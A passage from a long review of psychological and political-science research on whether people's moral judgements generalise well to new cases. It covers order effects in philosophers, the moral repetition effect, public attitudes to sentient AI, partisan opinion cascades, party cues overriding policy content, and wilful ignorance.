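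It is harder to say whether the participants generalised *well*. Universalising requires deciding whose interests count, and the stories mostly settle this in advance. In one version, John runs a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died, but participants still took the fishermen's losses into account. Nobody asked them about the fish's own interests, and the stories treat fish only as something to catch. Universalising also requires choosing which rule to imagine everyone following. Levine and colleagues point out that John's act fits both "everybody may use the hook" and "everybody named John may use the hook". Universalising can't explain why most people find the second rule silly.

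### When the bad cases become rare

Experience can also shift a person's standards without teaching her anything about right and wrong. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers used ratings from an earlier group to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. In one ethical proposal, participants would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, researchers would give them a plant that causes itching as a remedy for itching. In an unethical one, participants would lick frozen human faeces.

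For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the other half, it began to fall after the first 96 proposals and ended at about 4%. These students started to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved, while the first group's standards stayed about the same.

Grading on a curve would have this effect. Suppose a student always rejects the worst third of the proposals she is seeing, and those that aren't unethical split evenly between ethical and ambiguous. At first she rejects only unethical proposals. By the end, she also rejects about 61% of the ambiguous ones, though those proposals are no worse than before. The students in the experiment seem to have judged each proposal partly by comparison with the others, though not necessarily by such a strict rule.

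Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether dots were blue. It persisted when they warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told participants to be consistent and paid them for it. When they made blue dots more common, the effect reversed and participants stopped counting some dots as blue. They tested the warnings and payments only with dots, so a real ethics board that knew about the effect might resist it better.

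Sometimes a moving standard is sensible. Gilbert gave the Harvard Gazette (2018) the example of an emergency room doctor. On a night full of gunshot wounds, someone with a broken arm may have to wait, but on a quiet night the doctor should see him at once. Her standard moves because patients compete for her limited time. An ethics board has no similar reason to change its standards, because approving one proposal doesn't use up anything that another needs.

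The experiment can show that the students' standard moved, but not whether their judgement got worse. Giving people a plant that makes them itch and telling them that it will help is fairly nasty, and perhaps it seemed tolerable only when compared with the frozen faeces.

The study bears only indirectly on generalising by learning. The students were never told how the experiments turned out and never heard from the participants, so they lacked the losses that an online learner uses to correct herself. Without this feedback, they adjusted to how often bad proposals came up, which doesn't affect whether a particular proposal is acceptable.

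### Philosophers and the order of the questions

If training and reflection make moral judgement more stable, moral philosophers' judgements should be more stable than students'. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* using pairs of dilemmas. They included the two trolley cases that Ngo used, calling them Switch (pulling the lever) and Push (pushing the man).

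The order in which people see these cases affects how they judge Switch. They tend to accept it when they see it first, but often condemn it when they see Push first. They tend to condemn Push in either order. The order effect was about as large in philosophers as in the two comparison groups.

The order of the cases even seemed to influence which principles philosophers accepted. At the end of the experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good result is worse than causing it as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also varied the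 order of a second pair of dilemmas, about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%. The order affected respondents with doctorates and a background in ethics about as much, with figures of 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that some philosophers reach a verdict for reasons they are unaware of and then choose a principle to match.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) followed this up with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Across both groups, 24% of those who saw Switch first rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who saw Switch second. Philosophers who specialised in ethics, already knew the trolley problem or said their opinions about it were stable were no less affected by the order than the rest.

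They also tested whether wording mattered. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, so each saves 200 on average. In the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when it was worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when it was worded in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

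Half the participants were told to reflect carefully, consider other versions of each case and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but this did not reduce the effects of order or wording. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' verdicts.

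These results bear most directly on endorsed judgement, because hardly anyone would defend a verdict by saying that they had read another case first. The experiments look like a small-scale version of Wei Dai's worry about the order in which people encounter arguments. They are also troubling because they found shifts even on dilemmas that philosophers have discussed for decades. Verdicts may well shift more on dilemmas that nobody has discussed.

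But the order of the cases barely changed some judgements. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, the average rating for Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating for Push only fell from 5.5 to 5.2. The order affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases, but almost never which one they thought was worse. Only 2% of participants rated Switch as worse than the case they compared it with.

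The larger study also found no real order effect on principles, with 59% of philosophers accepting the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The two studies weren't identical, and too few philosophers took part under the original conditions for a proper comparison. Still, philosophers may be steadier in their principles than the 2012 result suggested.

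The experiment also asked for little reflection. The typical participant in the reflective group spent 98 seconds on the first dilemma. This shows that a short pause doesn't help, but people who reflect for weeks and argue with friends might do better. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel didn't know whether the warning would weaken the effect or strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent.

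### Whether exposure corrects judgement or dulls it

Pressman's argument relies on the claim that people's bad reactions to new things fade as they get used to them. Psychologists have studied something similar for over fifty years, the *mere exposure effect*, which is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. They have found it in more than a hundred experiments.

However, researchers who pooled 268 estimated curves from 81 articles found that liking rises with exposure but then levels off and can fall. This pattern held for things people see but not for things they hear. That slightly weakens Pressman's argument, which relies mainly on the phonograph and rock music, though hearing a few sounds in a laboratory is very different from living with a phonograph. The curve also fits poorly with the idea that exposure reveals what a person's values implied all along.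 If early viewings revealed that a picture was good, it would be odd for later viewings to make it seem worse.

Experiments on repeated exposure to wrongdoing are a closer test of moral judgement. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who judged wrongdoing less severely after reading the same description of it several times. Repetition seems to work by making people less angry. The opposite result was also plausible, because a repeated story may stand out more and so seem worse.

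The effect also appears outside the laboratory. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, researchers texted headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, to 607 American adults as they went about their lives. After 15 days, participants rated these acts as less unethical than ones they hadn't seen before, even though they found the repeated headlines more believable.

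Participants judged familiar wrongs more mildly than new ones, even though having heard of a wrong before doesn't excuse it. The repeated headline gave them no new information about what the company had done, so their judgement didn't change because they had learned more about the case. Since anger often makes people unfair, someone could argue for judging all the wrongs more mildly, but that wouldn't justify doing so only for the familiar ones. It is hard to see how participants could endorse the change.

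Living with something, unlike rereading a description of it, can teach a person what the description leaves out. Hitchens judged waterboarding more harshly after experiencing it, whereas reading about it repeatedly might have made his judgement milder. Exposure can therefore correct a judgement by adding information, but repetition without new information can dull it, and in ordinary life people usually experience both effects together.

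An experiment could test whether exposure dulls people's reactions to unfamiliar practices or corrects them. Participants would live for several months with two unfamiliar practices that people dislike about equally at first, one harmless and one that turns out to hurt somebody. If acceptance of each rose from 3 to 5 out of 10, exposure would mostly be dulling their reactions. If acceptance of the harmless one rose to 7 and acceptance of the harmful one fell to 1, exposure would be correcting them. Pressman's second step would be true of both practices in the first case and only one in the second, but his argument doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

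Effron's result also fits with the one about ethics boards. People judge a wrong more harshly when wrongs of that kind are rare, and more mildly when they keep hearing about it, so their verdict depends on how often something comes up as well as on how bad it is. These results give some reason to doubt that long experience alone improves judgement.

### Moral concern for AI systems

Most of these experiments use invented cases, but with AI systems, people are judging a possible new kind of being as it develops. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Manoli, Ladak and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 3,500 American adults in one round in 2021 and two in 2023. The Sentience Institute, a research group, ran the survey and recruited participants to match the census on age, income, education and several other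 characteristics.

In 2023, 38% of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. An earlier version of the paper, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), reported that moral concern for AI systems was higher in 2021 than the researchers had predicted and had increased by 2023.

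A person can consistently support both rights for sentient programs and a ban on creating them. Someone who thinks a sentient program could suffer may want to protect any that exist and prevent people from making more. Someone else may support the ban out of fear of such programs and not care about their welfare at all. These two people would agree about the ban now but disagree sharply once somebody broke it. Alexander described this kind of hidden disagreement.

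The survey partly tests how people generalise before they encounter a new case, since most respondents were judging a being they didn't think they had met. More than a third were willing to extend legal rights to it, although every rule they had learned about rights presumably came with examples of humans, or at least of living things. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the size principle, under which people should have limited rights to the kinds of being they had been taught about.

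The survey doesn't show why concern rose between 2021 and 2023, so the rise may not be an example of generalising by learning. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people held a conversation with a machine for the first time. Some respondents may have thought harder about sentience. Others may have responded to a program that writes in a friendly way, which is not good evidence that it feels anything. Nobody knows whether any of these systems is sentient, so we can't check respondents' answers.

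Answers also vary with who is asked and what is at stake. People recruited through Prolific, an online panel, expressed less moral concern for AI than the representative sample did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in age, education and politics. The fishing experiments also used an online panel, so their results may not reflect the wider population either. And people may be less willing to support rights for AI when it means giving up a useful product than when they are only answering a survey.

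### What vignettes leave out

Participants have to understand a story about an unfamiliar choice, so experimenters build it out of familiar things. John's fishing hook is new, but everyone in the experiment already knows about fishing, neighbours and running out of food. His problem is only slightly outside what participants have learned from, so people who judge it well might still judge a decision about copied minds badly.

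The story also removes much of the difficulty, because participants have to do only the last of Armstrong's three steps, weighing the concepts that matter. They learn at the outset how many hooks will destroy the fishery and that nobody else will use one. Real fishermen often did not discover that they had passed the limit until the fish were gone.

The unstable verdicts are also hard to extrapolate to real choices. Someone who will never have to decide whether to push a man off a bridge has little reason to settle what she thinks about it. Faced with a real choice, she might think more carefully and get better advice, or she might do worse because she was frightened and in a hurry. Experimenters can't test this with the real choices that matter most, because those are dangerous or irreversible.

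These experiments are least useful for testing Wyeth's claim that people generalise when the situation arises, since that may take years. Most participants spent less than an hour on the studies, and none saw any consequences. Researchers could test the claim better by surveying the same people about a new technology before it arrives and again after they have lived with it. They could also check for value drift, for example by asking respondents now what evidence would persuade them that an AI system deserves legal rights, then checking years later whether those who changed their minds had seen any such evidence.

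## Whether new issues are absorbed into existing ideologies

The people who judged John's fishing hook did so alone, without being told what their friends thought. People rarely encounter political issues that way. By the time a woman hears about a proposed ban on a new technology, she often knows which party supports it. She can work out a view from her own values or adopt the view of people she trusts. She might agree with her party either way, but in the first case she has applied her values to the new issue, and in the second she may not have.

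### How few people held an ideology

The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that most people had an ideology to apply. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) measured what he called *constraint*, which is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. For example, if a man opposes expanding Social Security, an observer might guess that he also opposes steeply progressive taxes, and among politicians that guess would usually be right.

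In 1956 interviews, a national sample of Americans explained in their own words what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. Converse sorted the respondents by the broadest idea each of them used.

| How people judged parties and candidates | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| Relied on an abstract scale, nearly always liberal to conservative | 2.5% |
| Mentioned such a scale, but didn't rely on it much or may not have understood it | 9% |
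| Asked which social groups would gain or lose | 42% |
| Credited or blamed a party for good or bad times, or cared about a single policy | 24% |
| Mentioned no policy at all | 22.5% |

When interviewers went back in 1960 and asked directly what "liberal" and "conservative" meant, 37% of respondents couldn't say, and only 17% gave a broad meaning. Many of the rest thought the difference was about spending or saving money.

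Converse described a man who called himself a strong socialist because he was a working man and socialists stood up for working men against the rich. Yet the man told an interviewer he felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse thought he would have answered differently if the interviewer had mentioned what good socialists believe. Converse called this way of thinking "ideology by proxy", because such people will follow an ideology once someone they trust tells them what it requires.

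In Converse's account, a tiny number of people put belief systems together, and everyone else receives them as packages. Learning which beliefs go together is much easier than learning why. The packages can also change. Converse pointed out that the American temperance movement, which by the 1960s seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans, had important allies on the urban left some eighty years earlier. Temperance doctrine offered good arguments for both alliances.

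Later researchers have found more ideology than Converse did. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, read recent interviews like those Converse used and concluded that the share of Americans with an organised set of political beliefs had risen dramatically. He also argued that earlier researchers had missed many people who have such beliefs but never use a word like "liberal". These people take positions on three or more policies and know as much about politics as those who do use such words. One of his examples is a nurse who called herself a moderate and agreed with Republicans about military spending and with Democrats about health care, abortion and taxing the wealthy. *Static stability and evolving constraint*, which uses surveys that returned to the same people in the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, also reports increasing ideological thinking and calls the public's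 supposed incoherence "overstated and outdated".

But opinions can go together without one following from another. If a woman's views on taxes and welfare both come from a principle about the role of the state, changing her mind about one should tend to change her mind about the other. Political scientists call this *dynamic constraint*. Coppock and Green (2022) found little sign of it even among political elites, whose opinions line up much more closely than the public's. They also ran an experiment that suggests elites may be more likely to be criticized for inconsistency, in which case some of their consistency would come from social pressure rather than principle.

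This evidence makes it hard to argue that most people reduce their values to a simple system and then consult it, since neither the nurse nor the socialist had done so. A more plausible version of the claim is that parties and movements, rather than individuals, maintain a few packages of belief and add new issues to them, and that people adopt the additions because they already belong to the group.

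### The same issues in ten worlds

If people's values decide which ideology a new issue joins, the issue should join the same one every time history is rerun. Nobody can rerun history for real issues, but *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) found a way to do it on a small scale.

Macy and colleagues recruited 4,581 people online for two experiments, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In the first, 2,271 people gave their opinions on 20 statements about possible future controversies, including robot lawyers, licences for jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few settled opinions and the parties differed little.

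Participants were randomly divided into ten "worlds" of equal size. In two of these, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, each person saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement in that world, and the statement was printed in blue for Democrats or red for Republicans. Their answer then counted toward what the next person saw. Nobody knew that other worlds existed.

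The parties didn't differ significantly on any statement in the two worlds without this information, but they often did in the other eight. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points without the information and 29 with it. Among everyone else, it was 8 without and 21 with. In one world, Democrats favoured robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty, while Republicans favoured great books, obedience and petrol engines. Someone who saw only that world could easily have explained why each party's positions belonged together.

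The results in the other worlds would have contradicted the explanation. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it, while in four others the reverse happened. Across all pairs of these eight worlds and all 20 statements, the party more likely to agree differed 49% of the time, about as often as if a coin toss had decided it for each statement in each world.

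The worlds differed in which opinions went together, as well as on single issues. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to disagree that life will be better in 100 years, while in another they tended to agree. On average, the correlations between statements in one world explained only 3% of the variation in correlations between the same statements in another.

The first few people to respond had a lot of influence. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond to a statement had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came after. The correlation was still 0.65 when Macy and colleagues left the first hundred people out of the later group.

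A simple model shows how so few people can matter so much. Suppose Democrats and Republicans answer in pairs, one of each, and nobody has any prior leaning. Each person takes the side shown for their party with probability 0.6. If Democrats are ahead, a pair adds one to their lead when the Democrat agrees and the Republican disagrees, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It takes one off with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. From a lead of k, the chance that the lead ever disappears is (0.16/0.36)ᵏ. If it does disappear, each party is equally likely to end up ahead, so the chance that the sides finally reverse is

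½ × (0.16/0.36)ᵏ.

| Early lead, k | Chance that sides reverse, if people follow their party 60% of the time | If they follow it 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 33% |
| 3 | 4% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.9% |

When everyone sees the running result, the first three people can largely determine the outcome, even though each later person has a 40% chance of going against their party. In the chain of learners, by contrast, each learner heard only the person just before her, and the first person's rule soon stopped mattering.

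The design made this kind of lock-in more likely. *The marginal majority effect*, a later paper that reuses the data, points out that participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a tiny lead had the same effect as a huge one. Macy and colleagues defend this as realistic, since people usually know which party backs an idea but not how popular it is within each party. They couldn't rule out that the worlds would have converged in a longer experiment, although they saw no sign of it.

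In the second experiment, 2,310 people could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. They first had to choose an explanation for their own party's position, then make the prediction, and then give their own opinion. Macy and colleagues expected this to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but it weakened it. People's predictions went against the display 38% of the time, perhaps because the task made them think about how the statement related to their party. As a result, the sides became more predictable, and the opinions of people in the worlds without influence were now a better guide to which side each party would take (a correlation of 0.69) than the opinions of the first ten people (0.42).

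People's existing values do pull new issues towards one party or the other, and the outcome depends on how strong that pull is relative to social influence. Macy and colleagues chose statements with a weak pull, and they accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on matters such as abortion. A new issue that obviously resembles an old one should behave more like abortion than like robot lawyers.

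Early movers in real politics are mostly politicians, journalists and campaigners rather than a random handful of people, and they may choose positions that fit their ideology. That would make real alignments more predictable than the experimental ones, but not completely predictable, because leaders also respond to rivals, donors and accidents. Macy and colleagues mention President Nixon, who imposed wage and price controls in 1971. Ordinary Republicans then changed their minds about a policy their party had long opposed.

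For the claim that ideologies are attractors, this means that a forecaster could have predicted that the parties would split on many of these statements, but not which party would want robot lawyers. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* derives a similar result from a mathematical model in which people copy their own side and avoid the other. If opinion starts out evenly divided within both parties, a few people changing their minds can send the parties to opposite extremes. But if one option starts out more popular in both parties, the larger party can't completely adopt the less popular option, so first impressions of an issue limit how the parties can divide over it.

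"Collapse" is still too strong for what individuals did in these worlds. They sided with their party 62% of the time when they could see its position, and 51% when they couldn't. If a Democrat had about a 62% chance of agreeing when her party was shown in favour and a 38% chance when it was shown against, then her party's position changed about a quarter of such answers. These small effects on many individuals added up to large and arbitrary divisions between the groups.

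### When the party contradicts the person's own values

Robot lawyers were new to everyone, so participants may have had no view for their party to override. Welfare is a familiar issue on which liberals and conservatives already disagree. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen tested what happens when a party's position on welfare goes against its supporters' beliefs.

He gave students what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed welfare scheme. One version was more generous than any in the United States, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, two years of college tuition and a guaranteed job when the benefits ended. The other was harsher than any, with $250 a month, partial medical insurance and a lifetime limit of a year and a half on benefits. The report also stated that 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported the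 scheme, and 10% of the other's.

Students who saw a scheme with no party attached judged it by its contents. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the generous scheme 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. When they read that Democrats backed the harsh scheme and Republicans the generous one, they rated the harsh one 5.00 and the generous one 3.20. Conservatives who saw both schemes side by side also switched to the one their party backed, in their case from the harsh scheme to the generous one.

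| | Generous scheme | Harsh scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, no party named | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals, own party backs the harsh scheme | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party named | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives, own party backs the generous scheme | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Conservatives who knew the parties' positions claimed to have read the report as closely as those who didn't, and remembered about as many details of the schemes, so the students hadn't just skimmed it for the name of their party. Liberals who considered themselves well informed about welfare were no less swayed by the parties' positions than other liberals. Yet students in these experiments mostly attributed their opinions to the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government, and thought the parties' views had mattered much less.

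Cohen thinks people use their party's position to work out what a policy means. A Republican may see a job-training programme as helping people to help themselves if he hears that Republicans support it, and as another waste of public money if he hears that they oppose it. His values stay the same in both cases, but he thinks the programme involves different ones. Cohen's fourth study supports this, since party positions affected opinions by changing what participants assumed about the policy's factual qualities and its moral meaning.

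These were small experiments on selected people. The first used 79 students, whom Cohen had chosen for their strong views, and the other two described here used fewer. The reports also quoted politicians from each side, so some students may have responded to their arguments. When Cohen removed the quotations and told liberals only that Democrats opposed the generous scheme, their average rating still fell from 5.20 to 4.07, a large drop, but one that left them near the middle of the scale.

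In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope made use of the fact that Donald Trump had taken both sides of many issues. They told some Americans that he supported a liberal position on a policy and told others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held. Those who moved most readily included people who knew little about politics, people who strongly approved of Trump, and people who called themselves conservatives. For some of these conservatives, the label seems to have expressed loyalty to a group as much as it described their beliefs.

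Trump was an unusually dominant leader, so other politicians might not have moved people as far. People rely less on their party's position when they have clear information about the policy, according to a study co-written by the psychologist Ryan McKay and described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. Similarly, telling the philosophers who judged trolley cases to reflect didn't stop the order of the questions from affecting their answers.

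### When it makes sense to follow the party

Someone who follows her party may be reasoning well, since nobody has time to study every proposal on welfare, trade and water quality. If her party's experts share her values and know more than she does, their support for a scheme is good evidence that she would support it too if she looked into it. Cohen himself makes the related point that people can usually assume others in their group share their moral outlook on matters the group cares about.

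Suppose a voter reads a summary of a new policy and has a 60% chance of reaching the judgement she would endorse after careful study. Her party has an 80% chance of reaching the same judgement, and its mistakes are independent of hers. When she and the party disagree, the chance that the party is right is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44,

or about 73%. She should follow it.

If the issue is new and the party took its side because of what the first few people happened to say, the party has a 50% chance of being right, and only a 40% chance when it disagrees with her. She would then do better to trust her own reading, but she can't easily tell which kind of issue she is facing, because the party is nearly unanimous in both cases. If its members are mostly copying each other, the agreement of two hundred politicians may contain no more information than the opinions of the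 first three.

The shortcut is therefore most reliable on old issues that many people in the party have examined separately, and least reliable on new ones, where people need it most. The defence also works less well for Cohen's students than for ordinary voters, because the students had the details in front of them and understood them. If they still reasoned that Democrats in Congress must know something good about a harsh scheme, they should have given their party's judgement as a reason for their opinion, and most didn't.

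### Measuring how simply people think

If people take a package of beliefs from their party, they might be expected to think about issues in a simple way. Psychologists measure this with *integrative complexity*, a score from 1 to 7 that trained readers give to a passage of speech or writing. They look for *differentiation*, which means recognising more than one side or aspect of an issue, and *integration*, which means connecting those aspects to each other. The even numbers are for passages that fall in between. A person discussing police drones might get these scores:

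| Score | What the reader looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One point of view | "Police drones invade people's privacy, and we should ban them." |
| 3 | Several aspects, not connected | "Drones invade people's privacy. On the other hand, they find missing children." |
| 5 | A connection between the aspects | "The better drones get at finding children, the more they can see of everyone else, so we have to give up some of one to get the other." |
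| 7 | A wider principle that organises the connections | "Every new search power brings this trade-off, and courts, police and public opinion each change how it works out, so any rule should adjust as they do." |

The score measures the structure of someone's reasoning, not its quality. "Slavery is wrong" gets a 1, while a plantation owner who weighed the interests of planters, merchants and the cotton trade against each other could get a 5.

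The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed in 1986 that how complex people's thinking is depends heavily on the issue. In his *value pluralism model*, an issue that sets two values against each other makes people uncomfortable, and they deal with this with as little effort as they can. If someone cares much more about one of the values, she plays down the other and has an easy answer. If she cares strongly about both, and about equally, she has to think about trade-offs. Tetlock asked students to rank a list of values and write down their thoughts on several policies. They tended to write in more complex ways about policies that set their most important values against each other, particularly when they had ranked those values close together.

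This gives Isaiah Berlin's view of conflicting values a psychological counterpart. It also suggests why the same person might sound ideological about gun control but philosophical about euthanasia. She simplifies her values only on issues where one of them clearly outweighs the others.

Lucian Conway and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Are Conservatives Really More Simple-Minded than Liberals?* (2016). Earlier research had suggested that liberals think in more complex ways than conservatives. Conway and colleagues scored the complexity of what students wrote on many topics and what candidates in the 2004 presidential election said, and found little or no overall difference. Liberals were more complex on some topics and conservatives on others. So showing that an ideology simplifies its holders' thinking requires looking at more than the issues most central to it.

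Complexity can also change quickly. In 1977, Peter Suedfeld and Tetlock compared messages that governments produced during five international crises. The messages were less complex in the two crises that ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) than in the three that didn't (Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). This could mean that leaders who see only one side of a dispute are more likely to fight, or that leaders who have decided to fight stop discussing the other side. Five crises are too few to tell which, and a diplomatic message may not reveal what its author thinks. Still, the result suggests that people who can think in complex ways don't always do so when the stakes are highest.

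Tetlock's model and Cohen's experiments together suggest how a party might simplify a new issue. Police drones, for example, may at first raise a conflict between privacy and safety for almost everyone. One party might then start to talk about them only as a matter of privacy, and the other only as a matter of safety. If Cohen is right that people learn from their party which values are at stake, loyal members of both parties would no longer see a conflict or have a reason to think about trade-offs. Researchers could check this by scoring the complexity of what people write about an issue before and after the parties take sides. If complexity fell only among people who knew their party's position, that would be good evidence that the party had simplified the issue for them.

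### Opinion about AI

Artificial intelligence is a good current test, because both American parties have principles that could lead them to support or oppose it. A conservative could oppose it to protect children, work and religious ideas about human beings, or support it to promote free markets and military strength. A liberal could oppose it because of lost jobs and the power of large companies, or support it for its uses in medicine and education. Someone who knew what the parties believed in 2020 couldn't have predicted from that which would be more hostile to AI in 2030.

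In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Republicans had been more concerned in earlier Pew surveys, so the parties had converged on this question. Republicans were more likely to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, but this gap may have had little to do with AI, because a Republican had just become president and people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it.

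A general question about concern may also fail to reveal a division. Two people can both be worried about AI, one because it might replace her and the other because a foreign government might build it first, and they would want opposite policies. The parties would probably divide first over particular laws, once well-known politicians had taken sides on them. A stronger test would be to ask the same people every year about several specific proposals and which party they think supports each one. If people's opinions come from their values, those who don't know the parties' positions should divide along the same lines as those who do. If people are following their party, the division should appear mainly among those who know its position, and only after they have learned it.

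Comparing countries could serve as a rough version of Macy's parallel worlds. If left-wing parties came to favour strict limits on AI almost everywhere, that would suggest that something in left-wing values leads to that position. If they favoured limits in some countries and opposed them in others, the choices of early movers would be a better explanation. The comparison is less precise than the experiment because countries differ in many other ways and their politicians copy each other. Agreement between countries would therefore be weaker evidence than disagreement.

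## Self-serving reasoning and whether intelligence corrects it

A person doesn't need a party to lead her away from her own values, because self-interest can do it too. Suppose a man believes that it is wrong to hurt animals for trivial reasons, and also likes cheap eggs. He could stop buying the eggs or give up the belief. But he could also keep both, by:

- never finding out how the hens live
- deciding that the principle that matters here is feeding his family on a small budget
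- persuading himself that hens hardly feel anything.

He would still sincerely say that cruelty is wrong, but the belief would no longer affect what he buys. If people often do this, their stated values are a poor guide to how they will act in a new situation, even when those values would give a good answer. Greater intelligence might help him see through his own excuse, but it might also help him come up with a more convincing one.

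### The conclusion has to look justified

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and accept it only if they find enough. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have looked for different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. So the egg buyer may manage to believe that hens feel little pain, but he can't believe something that the facts he knows plainly contradict.

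In *Motivated Moral Reasoning*, Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2009) say that people making moral judgements can adjust both how responsible they hold somebody for an act and which moral principles they use to judge it.

Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning is probably weakest in unfamiliar cases. Ethical Systems' *Motivated Reasoning* (2020), a practical leaflet, warns that people are more likely to reason this way when rules are vague. Rules for unfamiliar cases are usually vague, since nobody has yet needed precise ones. For example, someone who wants to delete the creatures in Wei Dai's computer game can find excuses far more easily than someone who wants cheap eggs.

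### Declining to know

The best-known experiment on avoiding information is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Participants chose between taking $6, which gave an anonymous partner $1, and taking $5, which gave the partner $5 too. When they could see both people's payments, 74% chose the equal split.

Other choosers knew what they would earn but not what their partners would. A coin toss had already decided between two sets of payments.

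| | Chooser gets | Partner gets, if their interests conflict | Partner gets, if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Participants could click a button for free to find out which set of payoffs applied. According to a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, 44% chose without looking. When interests did conflict, only 37% took the fair $5 option, half the share in the plain version. In this group, everyone who hadn't looked took the $6, while three-quarters of those who had looked took the $5.

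Anyone who thought the fair choice was worth making in the plain version should also have clicked the button to look. Without the information, both options give the partner $3 on average, so people who don't look might as well take the extra dollar. But someone who looks and then does what is best for her partner earns $5.50 on average, and her partner gets $5. Compared with taking the $6 blindly, looking costs her 50 cents and gains her partner $2. That is the same rate as in the plain version, where the fair choice cost her $1 and gained her partner $4.

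Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, offer a model of why people avoid finding out how their choices affect others. In the model, a person cares what her choices reveal about her, including to herself. If she knowingly takes $6 and leaves someone with $1, she learns that she is fairly selfish. If she never finds out what the other person gets, she can go on believing that she would have been fair if she had known.

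People may also avoid clicking because it takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because they often feel less responsible for something they merely failed to do. In a comment on the original study, Larson and Capra (2009) addressed these possibilities by making choosers open one of two folders, marked "reveal" and "do not reveal". Both options took the same time. The researchers also arranged the payments so that they couldn't tell who had chosen what. Fair choices still fell from 78% to 22% when interests conflicted, and 53% of those with the option declined to look. The experiment had only 54 students, half of them choosers, but its results make the effort of clicking an unlikely explanation for the whole effect.

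People also avoid learning how others have treated them. In *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers*, participants could choose not to know whether an offer was unequal, and 52.6% did so. Those who chose not to know rejected 5.7% of the unfair offers, compared with 38.7% among those who chose to know. Some of the first group might have accepted unfair offers anyway, so not knowing may explain only part of the gap.

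### Excuses and inattention

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined the results of experiments like these, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and that generous choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, from about 55% to 39%.

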